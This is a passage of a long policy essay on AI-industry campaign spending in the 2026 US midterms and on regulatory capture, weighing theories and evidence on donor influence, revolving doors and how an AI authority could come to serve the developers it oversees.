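Chamon and Kaplan predicted that groups with a narrow interest would give to only one side in a race, and mostly to candidates who were going to win easily. They found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990. The patterns are consistent with groups threatening candidates, but also with the simpler explanation that groups want to be on good terms with the winner.

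The more legislators defy a super PAC's threat to spend against them, the less each has to fear. In July 2026 Leading the Future still had $31 million in reserve, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had just spent about $8 million against one candidate, so the reserve would have paid for nearly four more campaigns of that size. A legislator who sponsors a strict AI bill alone can expect to be a target. If a hundred colleagues join her, each has about a 4 per cent chance of being targeted.

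### Dependence without a bargain

Lawrence Lessig thinks the main problem is politicians' dependence on donors, which is missed by looking only for bargains between them. In *Republic, Lost* (2011) he calls this dependence corruption. He contrasts the hope in Federalist 52 for a House "dependent on the people alone" with today's House, whose members also depend on the people who fund their campaigns. He estimated that only about 0.05 per cent of Americans gave the legal maximum to any congressional candidate in 2010. Candidates must please this small group before they can compete for everyone else's votes, and they spend so much time asking for money that they learn to anticipate what donors want.

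The legal scholar Richard Hasen objected that Lessig was really complaining about inequality, because dependence on funders would do little harm if they were a perfect cross-section of the public. The distinction between corruption and inequality matters legally because the US Supreme Court lets legislatures limit political money to prevent corruption but not to make citizens' influence more equal. Since *Citizens United* in 2010, the Court has also defined corruption narrowly as the exchange of money for favours, which excludes dependence as Lessig describes it.

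If politicians do depend on the wealthy, policy should follow the views of the wealthy when they disagree with other citizens. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) tested this using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each proposed change, the study compared the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and major interest groups, then checked whether the change happened within four years.

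Gilens and Page found that the views of affluent people made a large difference to policy. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. The views of interest groups also had an effect. When Gilens and Page controlled for both, the views of the average citizen had almost no effect.

Critics thought this conclusion was too strong. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and affluent groups agreed on nearly 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53 per cent of the time. When two groups want such similar things, it is also statistically difficult to tell which one the government was responding to.

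Replying to a related criticism, Gilens said that such agreement gives ordinary people only "democracy by coincidence", because they get what they want only as long as richer people want it too. The distinction is fair, but the data don't settle how little influence average citizens would have when richer people disagreed with them. The study also compares middle-income people with those at the 90th percentile, few of whom could give a super PAC $12.5 million. Its interest-group results are probably the better guide to what an organised AI industry could achieve.

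### Two networks of AI money

Until recently AI companies spent little on politics. James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before, while Anthropic spent $720,000. Federal lobbying filings list the issues a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for.

The election money is much larger and came from both sides of an argument within the industry. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would replace state laws. Public First wants stricter rules, including compulsory disclosure by developers of the most capable models, and opposes federal limits on what states can do. Both groups have good principled reasons for their positions, and both have donors with money at stake. Investors in AI companies would gain from fewer rules, while a large developer may find strict rules easier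 to meet than smaller rivals do.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known funders | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | $13 million to $19 million for him |
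| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Most of these totals come from NDTV Profit (2026), which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised, according to Scripps News (2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic gave millions on condition that the group not spend them on elections. Such a condition may change less than it appears to, because the donation can cover other expenses and free up other money for elections.

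Bores, a New York state legislator, had written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) notes that the seat was so safe that the primary would probably decide who held it. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was nowhere near the front of the field at the time, and that he used the attacks to introduce himself to voters as the industry's enemy.

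On 23 June 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four points. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation and told the AI companies on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either side. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*; HR NEWS). It is impossible to say whether Bores would have won without the AI money on both sides, because it may have both made him a contender and kept him from winning.

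The race may have mattered more to politicians who weren't in it. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's agreement becomes a target, while Public First signaled support for anyone who regulates AI. Two signals of equal strength might cancel out, as Grossman and Helpman's model predicts when both sides have a lobby. But the public has no lobby of its own in this contest, only the support of one part of the industry that partly agrees with it.

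### What a win rate can show

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the winners were in safe seats. If each of the 48 had a 90 per cent chance of winning before the network spent anything, about 43 would have won without its help. Public First backed fewer candidates and won fewer of its races, but that comparison is also weak evidence of what the spending achieved. If all 17 of its races had been coin tosses, it would have had nearly a one in three chance of winning ten or more.

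A useful test would compare each result with what was likely before the money arrived, but neither network's record allows that. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's general-election money went largely to candidates whose seats looked safe.

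Gifts to candidates who were always going to win make more sense as a way to get meetings than as a way to change results. The winner will sit on committees for the next two years, and she may remember who helped. A high win rate also makes the network's next threat more convincing, even if the network had nothing to do with the wins.

Defeats are just as hard to interpret. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost in a state that President Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, according to Miller and colleagues, or more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit. Most of it came in the final weeks because she was at risk of losing. Spending on candidates at risk of losing will look useless even if it wins them a few points. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts her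 share of the vote at 46.5 per cent, and nobody knows what it would have been without the ads.

Her defeat does show that $4.8 million was not enough to win in a bad year for her party. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost, though each had more than $500,000 from the same network. Flint was one of the three Republicans in seats that had looked reliable in the spring. Public First also backed Republicans who lost.

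### Votes against money

By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required an approval or changed zoning rules.

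Democrats won nearly everywhere in 2026, so candidates who ran against the AI industry would have done well even if nobody had cared about AI. Their success is therefore weak evidence that voters rejected the industry and its money. People can name many major factors in an exit poll, and 89 per cent named the cost of living as a crucial or major one, according to Hindustan Times' *How Democrats Coalesced Around the Economy to Pull Off a Stunning Victory* (2026). AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a survey from earlier in the year, cited by Rogelberg. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, but most still voted Republican.

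Politicians' behaviour is better evidence of donors' influence than the vote totals are. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. A donor cannot sue a politician who takes the money and changes his mind. A politician has reason to defy a donor if he believes voters will punish him more than the donor can, and many seem to have believed this in 2026.

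Donors also pulled back. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would give no more. Voters and people inside the companies resisted the money because the public knew whose it was.

That is encouraging for accountability, within limits. AI was in the news all year, and people can see a data centre from the road, but few of an AI authority's decisions would be so visible. If a legislator weakens the rule that lets auditors open the authority's files, donors will notice but voters almost certainly won't. In Grossman and Helpman's formula, *a* is higher when voters are watching, so the same politician can cost donors much more to influence on one bill than on another.

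Stopping a law also takes less influence than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and were ahead in two more, so they would need at least four Republicans. A group that wants no new AI law can succeed by keeping 41 senators on its side or persuading a president to use his veto, even if most of the public and most of Congress disagree with it. If a law does pass, the group can try to influence the agency that applies it, and favourable rules can earn back the money spent on the campaign.

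### Making money count for less

Some Democrats want to overturn *Citizens United* by constitutional amendment, which would need the approval of two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. In 2024 Maine voters acted without an amendment and capped gifts to super PACs at $5,000. Lessig's organisation supported the measure, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. The other remedies leave big donors free to spend and try to reduce the effect of their spending.

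Grossman and Helpman's formula shows what such remedies could do. Suppose a dollar of contributions is worth only *b* to a politician, because she loses votes by accepting it or has other sources of money. The testing rule then passes only if 2*b* ≥ 3*a*. If *b* falls from 1 to 1/2, the highest *a* at which the industry can buy its rule falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Disclosure lowers *b* by letting voters hold a campaign's funding against it. In a 2026 poll of three midwestern states, about three quarters of voters said funding from AI super PACs would make them less likely to support a candidate (Common Dreams, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 2026). A group that campaigns for AI regulation helped run the poll, and people do not always vote as they tell pollsters they will. But in a 2013 experiment, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack ad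 from an obscure group did less damage once viewers learned who had paid for it.

In 2026 viewers had little chance to learn this from the ads. The networks used names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC, and many of their ads praised a candidate for standing up to drug companies or supporting the president, without mentioning AI. Both networks also have nonprofit arms that can keep donors secret. The Intercept (2026) describes some groups in other races that set up new super PACs so late that their first reports weren't due until after the vote. A law could close that gap by requiring immediate reports in the last weeks of a campaign.

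Disclosure does little to counter the threat of political spending, because politicians have to know about the money to fear it. Leading the Future announced its fund of more than $100 million at the start.

Matching funds address the other half of the problem, the politician's need for money. New York City adds eight dollars of public money to each dollar of a resident's small donation, so a $50 gift is worth $450 to the candidate. Twenty such donors bring in $9,000, which gives a candidate a reason to spend an afternoon fundraising in a poor neighbourhood. Michael Malbin and colleagues found in 2012, when the match was six to one, that nearly 90 per cent of the city's small census areas had at least one small donor to a city council candidate. For state assembly candidates, who received no matching funds, the figure was 30 per cent.

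A generous match also makes a fake donor more valuable, so the city has to check where donations come from. Richard Pildes, a law professor, worries that small donors may reward extreme candidates, who are good at raising money online. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them, so a matching scheme cannot include the useful feature of automatically giving candidates more money to respond to a super PAC's attack.

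Vouchers let people contribute to campaigns even if they have no money to give. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers, which they can give to candidates for city office who accept limits on donations and spending. In a 2022 study, Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities in Washington and California and estimated that vouchers increased the number of donors by 350 per cent and the total raised by 53 per cent. More people also ran for office, and incumbents did worse. Comparing cities gives weaker evidence than random assignment, since Seattle may have been changing anyway, but other changes would not easily explain such a large rise in donors.

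The scheme has not kept big money out. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee that was trying to change the city council. Voters elected only two of the seven candidates it supported, partly, it seems, because the size of the gift became an issue. Fewer than one resident in ten used the vouchers in the early elections, and those who did tended to be older and better off than those who didn't.

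If the United States gave $100 in vouchers to each of its about 240 million eligible voters and only one in twenty used them, candidates would receive $1.2 billion, well above the corporate total for 2026. The money would be spread over every race, so a super PAC could still outspend any one candidate it chose. But a legislator who angered the AI industry could raise some money to reply to its ads from the people an AI authority is supposed to protect.

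## How a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates

An industry that fails to stop a law can still try to influence the agency that applies it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. The letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, although scholars have often cited it as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

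### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned Olney's expectation into a general theory. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he treated regulation as something the state supplies and industries acquire with votes and money. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or protection from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, controlled American air routes and had not let a new major airline start since 1938. Stigler's central claim was that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this claim in a discussion of AI.

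On this theory, the industry wins because it has a lot to gain, while everyone else loses only a little each. Engstrom (2013) calls this a structural problem because some groups find it much harder than others to organise. In the earlier example, a loss of $50 per household was too small to bring people to Congress, and the loss from a single agency decision is usually smaller. Suppose an AI authority is deciding whether to give its evaluators 30 or 60 days with each new model. The shorter period is worth $100 million to a developer and costs each of 100 million households $2 in added risk. The public loses twice what the developer gains, but a household would spend more than $2 worth of time finding out about the decision. The developer has a team working on it and will have the same team for the next decision.

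Stigler's theory predicts more capture than there is. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most airlines wanted to keep their protection, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated them.

### Test results that only two parties have seen

Stigler said little about how an agency could get away with serving an industry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole offered an answer in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a firm knows something about itself that the legislature doesn't, and an agency sometimes finds proof of it. The agency can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If it hides evidence that would hurt the firm, the firm keeps extra profit and can share it with the officials, through a bribe or something lawful such as a later job.

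Suppose evaluators discover a flaw that would delay a model and cost its developer 100. The developer can reward an official for hiding it, but only in roundabout ways that waste half the money, so its best offer is worth 50 to her. The legislature can stop the deal by paying her at least 50 for reporting the flaw. It can also reduce what the developer loses when a flaw is reported. If the flaw leads to a quick repair that costs the developer 40, the best offer falls to 20, and a much smaller reward is enough to get her to report it.

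A milder penalty can therefore make a regulator more honest, but it also gives the developer less reason to avoid flaws. Laffont and Tirole found a similar trade-off when the hidden information concerned a firm's costs. To make collusion less tempting, the legislature has to give the firm weaker incentives to be efficient.

An official whom nobody can influence may have to decide with less information. *Regulatory capture and quality* models an industry that can produce useful information but does so partly to win the official over. If she is immune to its influence, the industry has less reason to produce it. The legislature may therefore do better to accept some risk of capture. This argument is weaker where the law lets a regulator demand information, as the EU's AI Office can.

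### Officials who share the industry's outlook

Officials may also favour an industry without getting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they identify with, look up to, or know socially.

Kwak opens with the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that treated late fees as interest, which let a bank charge whatever its home state permitted. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator in 1996, and Smiley lost. Officials who saw a strong national banking system as their mission could have written the rule in good faith. According to ProMarket, Kwak thinks banks won over their regulators before the 2008 financial crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation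 was good for the public.

Cultural capture is plausible but almost impossible to prove, as Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Any regulatory decision has several possible causes, and nobody collects data on social ties between regulators and industry staff, such as whose children go to school together.

AI companies have the kind of status Kwak describes. Their staff know things that few outsiders know, and politicians like to appear with their chief executives. An evaluator may also have trained alongside the people whose model she is testing, and may expect to work with them again.

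### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. Stigler advised researchers to infer the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. When large textile firms stopped opposing a limit on cotton dust, one economist concluded that they wanted to keep out newcomers, who would have to buy the same equipment to meet the limit. The firms might also have stopped because the rule was popular or because American laws are hard to change.

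Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

- Say what the public interest was, in terms specific enough that someone else could show them to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the law as a measure of the public interest. If a statute requires an AI authority to keep models off the market until they pass certain tests, repeated exemptions depart from what elected lawmakers wanted. This measure doesn't help if the industry has already shaped the statute.

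Few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest American example, but even there they find it hard to establish how much the airlines caused. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, since firms rarely put their intentions in writing. That seems right for a scholar or a court, but a legislature designing an AI authority can guard against capture without waiting for proof of it.

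### An official with a job waiting

In the earlier model of elections, voters could hold an official to a rent of 12 by threatening to remove him. The threat worked because he would earn nothing outside office. Now suppose that the regulated industry will hire him if he is removed, and that the job is worth *J* to him at the start of the next term. Staying within the limit is still worth (*W* + *r*)/(1 − *d*), but grabbing the large rent *R* now brings him *W* + *R* + *dJ*. He restrains himself only if

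(*W* + *r*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *W* + *R* + *dJ*,

which rearranges to

*r* ≥ (1 − *d*)*R* − *dW* + *d*(1 − *d*)*J*.

The job adds *d*(1 − *d*)*J* to the rent that voters must tolerate. With *d* = 0.8, as before, a job worth *J* = 100 adds 16.

| Value of the industry job (*J*) | Rent that voters must tolerate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 250 | 52 |
| 550 | 100 |

In the last row, the official loses nothing by being removed, so voters can't deter him by threatening to remove him. To cancel the effect of a job worth 100, voters would have to triple his salary from 10 to 30. The same calculation applies to the head of an AI authority whom a president can dismiss, if the president objects to the abuse.

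The formula assumes that firms will hire an official however she behaved in office. If they hire only people with clean records, the prospect of a job can make officials more honest. An official in her last term would normally grab 100, because she has no election to fear. But if she expects a job worth 100 and would lose it by grabbing, restraint brings her *W* + *r* + *dJ*, while grabbing brings *W* + *R*. She will therefore accept any rent *r* of at least *R* − *dJ*, which is only 20.

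A job offer can do harm or good, depending on what employers reward. If they reward leniency, an official may start being lenient before they hire her.

### Evidence on the revolving door

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, provides some of the best evidence on what employers pay for when they hire former government staff. It tracks the revenue brought in by lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. That revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator left office, and the drop was immediate and lasting. The lobbyists still knew as much about legislation as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The study shows what that access was worth to clients, but not whether it changed any law.

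Patent examiners do work that is closer to an AI evaluator's. They decide whether a technical application meets a legal standard, and many later join firms that deal with the patent office. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that examiners weren't simply ending up at firms with good applications. The office issued lower-quality patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them.

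By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the patent study nearly shows a shift away from the public interest, but it doesn't show that any firm intended the shift. Examiners may have been trying to please firms that hadn't asked for anything.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who went on to join firms that defended such cases had generally been tougher at the SEC. They recovered more of the losses, for instance, and were more likely to pursue the chief executive. Lawyers based in Washington showed some sign of the opposite pattern.

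The two results are compatible if employers were hiring for different things. A law firm wants someone formidable in court, and a trial lawyer can show this in public. An examiner gains less by being strict, because nobody outside the office is likely to notice a well-judged rejection.

AI evaluators who hope to work for a developer later could have reason to be either tough or lenient. Developers need people who are good at finding dangerous flaws, so they might want to hire a tough evaluator. But her reports may be secret, and the only potential employers who know how tough she was may be the developers whose releases she delayed. That makes her position more like a patent examiner's than a trial lawyer's, so I expect job moves between AI laboratories and their regulator to do more harm than those between the SEC and the firms it regulates. Nobody has measured this yet. Rules that make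 former officials wait before joining a regulated firm could reduce the harm, but they would make recruitment harder.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, research and civil society. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of such systems. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel as important.

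| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding and steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Setting the agenda means influencing which questions policymakers ask. A company might present regulation as a choice between safety and beating China, or talk about the risks of generated images and leave out police and military uses. It can also propose its own safety policy as the starting point for the law. A company can do all of this without saying anything false, and some of it is useful. Wei and colleagues stress that regulators need the industry's expertise.

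Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Their ranking of the channels is also at least partly out of date, because AI companies and investors have since put well over $100 million into election campaigns. And a count of interviews shows which channels experts had noticed, which may not be the ones that worked.

They disagreed about the revolving door. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as rules took effect, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable hires. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He was known as a critic of the technology industry, but later joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

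Firms can try to influence American agencies through public written comments, which agencies usually have to invite before they issue a rule. A firm could in theory overwhelm an agency with technical material that only the firm understands. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

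Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that firms capture regulators through information. Trade associations may supply some of this information for their members, since they cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to make its case in a public comment. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, so they may not need to cite many sources to get the results they want.

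In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of influence, using their own list of 27 "mechanisms" that ranged from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had made of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

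The team found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and to evade or reinterpret existing law. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the specially collected articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The gap probably reflects how the team found the articles more than how much lobbying took place.

Few of the 249 instances would count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that breaks a copyright law, for example, has not necessarily changed how anyone applies that law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show whether any of these tactics affected regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. A count of news articles alone cannot support that conclusion. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

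In eight of the articles in the study, government officials themselves repeated the industry's view while arguing that their country had to stay competitive. They may have been under pressure, but they may also have believed what they said, as Kwak's theory would suggest.

### Borrowed models, computers and experts

An AI authority that wants to test a model before its release has to get it from the developer, whereas a food regulator can buy the product in a shop. If the law gives the authority no right to the model, the developer can refuse to provide it, or can respond to a critical report by delivering the next model late. Even if no developer threatens this, the head of a testing centre knows that her staff will have no unreleased models to test if developers stop cooperating, and she may soften her criticism of them as a result.

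Even with a legal right of access, evaluators need the developer's engineers to explain how the system works, and those engineers decide what to mention. This kind of control over information came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One example was GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than it had about earlier models. In the hospital case, the evaluators judged the developer's safeguards sufficient. If most of what they knew about the safeguards came from the developer, they could have evaluated them honestly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

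Testing also takes computing power. It costs much less than training, but a thorough test can still require thousands of long runs. The US testing centre's budget is $10 million, which is 1 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run of the kind one of the experts mentioned in 2024. If the authority uses the developer's servers to save money, the developer may be able to see what the evaluators are looking for.

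Academic researchers could provide a second opinion, but many depend on the same companies for money and computing power. At a conference on AI ethics, one expert asked a small group of researchers critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

Staff may be the hardest thing for a regulator to get on its own. According to the same interviews, some technical posts in government have no public funding, and companies have helped pay for them. One expert thought that more technical advisers in Congress would make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. This could be because advisers talk legislators out of bad ideas or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them. The same adviser can do both, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the difference.

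### The EU's code of practice, put to the test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which it defines to include harm to fundamental rights. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the AI Office that sets out how developers can comply, and finished it in July 2025. Critics whom Birhane and colleagues cite argued that each draft was weaker than the last, until protection for human rights became optional. The third draft did list risks to fundamental rights among those developers could consider, rather than those they had to assess. The final version names four risks that every developer signing its safety chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation.

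Companies had good access to the drafters. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that the drafters held special workshops for model developers, while civil society groups mostly had to post questions and vote on them through an online tool. There was a similar imbalance in 2023, when 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to one of Wei and colleagues' experts.

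Carpenter and Moss would first ask what the public interest was. The Act provides a reasonable basis for an answer, because elected lawmakers included fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. Someone could object that the Act leaves the drafters free to decide which risks matter most, but that objection is open to debate.

The changes to the text also suited developers, since checking a model's effects on people's rights across thousands of uses would be expensive. Executives at Meta and Google complained publicly in early 2025 that the drafts went too far, which is some evidence of intent.

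The weakest part of the case is the claim that lobbying caused the change. The drafters may have made it because a company that builds a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to screen job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for such uses. Proving that lobbying was the cause would require the workshop notes, or a comparison of companies' requests with the changes in the next draft. Without such evidence, capture remains plausible but unproven. Meta refused to sign the final code, so the drafters evidently did not give the company everything it wanted.

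The EU's digital omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, is harder to judge. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and Birhane and colleagues write that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call for simpler rules. But the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, and some national governments also wanted a delay.

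Carpenter's measure of the public interest cannot be used to judge the omnibus, because the European Parliament and the national governments changed the law themselves. If the industry did get its way, it did so by persuading the people who were supposed to direct the regulator. The same law introduced the ban on non-consensual AI nudes, which is hard to explain as a favour to the industry.

### Who gains from the charge of capture

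People who oppose a regulation often say that an industry has captured it. Carpenter and Moss note that such claims tend to come with calls to abolish the agency rather than repair it, and that Stigler himself reasoned this way. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the accusations in AI are sincere, particularly where the accuser stands to benefit. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI executives who asked for regulation wanted a government-protected cartel. He invests in companies that such a cartel would keep out, and he later helped fund the larger network of super PACs against strict AI rules. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and OpenAI's leaders, who had proposed a licensing system while they were ahead, also stood to gain.

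*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more general case against a central regulator, warning that groups besides AI companies may capture it. Schools, hospitals, media companies, lawyers and other professionals could lose business to AI, and they have long experience of lobbying. They might persuade the authority to hold back useful systems in the name of safety. Carpenter and Moss accept that groups other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator, so this danger deserves the same scrutiny and standard of proof as lobbying by developers.

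Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that the industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold off competitors. One of these three thought a licence would hardly matter as a barrier when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Another said AI companies had yet to turn their models into a commercial success, which was fair in early 2024 but is no longer true. Companies now have large revenues to protect, so they have more reason to want barriers than they did then.

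The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. Suppose a licensing system prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $3 billion, for a net benefit of $7 billion. If the industry then gets the tests shortened and the system prevents only $5 billion of harm, the public is still $2 billion a year better off than with no system. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. Abolishing the system would lose that $2 billion, and would probably please the companies that had weakened it.

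Suppose the licence also keeps competitors out and costs the public another $4 billion through higher prices and products that never appear. The system then does $2 billion more harm than good, so this is a case of strong capture. Abolishing the system would be better than leaving it alone, but restoring the tests and opening the market would be better still.

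## How small losses of accountability compound over time

If the industry gets a licensing system's tests shortened, the system may still do more good than harm, but that may not last. The shorter tests save developers money, and they can spend part of it on changing the next rule. Whether an AI authority remains accountable therefore depends partly on how fast the industry's gains build up and how fast elections, exposure and competition reduce them.

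### Money, rules and more money

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) calls this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A firm uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. He argues that firms with market power are more able to do this and need it more. Officials are more likely to believe a hint about a future job if the firm will clearly still exist in ten years. Such a firm also has more to lose if politicians turn against it.

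One of his examples is the East India Company, which in 1600 received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly. Whenever the monopoly was close to expiring, the company lobbied and paid bribes to extend it. It kept the monopoly until 1813 for most goods and until 1833 for tea, so an expiry date alone did little to restrain it.

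Reform may not break the loop if it changes only who holds formal power, as Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). Laws give people formal power, while money, organisation and armed force give them informal power. When a reform gives ordinary citizens more formal power, a rich elite has a reason to spend more on informal power to make up for its loss. After the American Civil War, for example, Black men in the South gained the vote, but many planter families kept their land. White elites used violence, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to take the vote away again in practice. A law that moved model approvals from a president to an independent board would likewise leave the developers with all their money, which they could use to win over the board.

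### A simple model of growing influence

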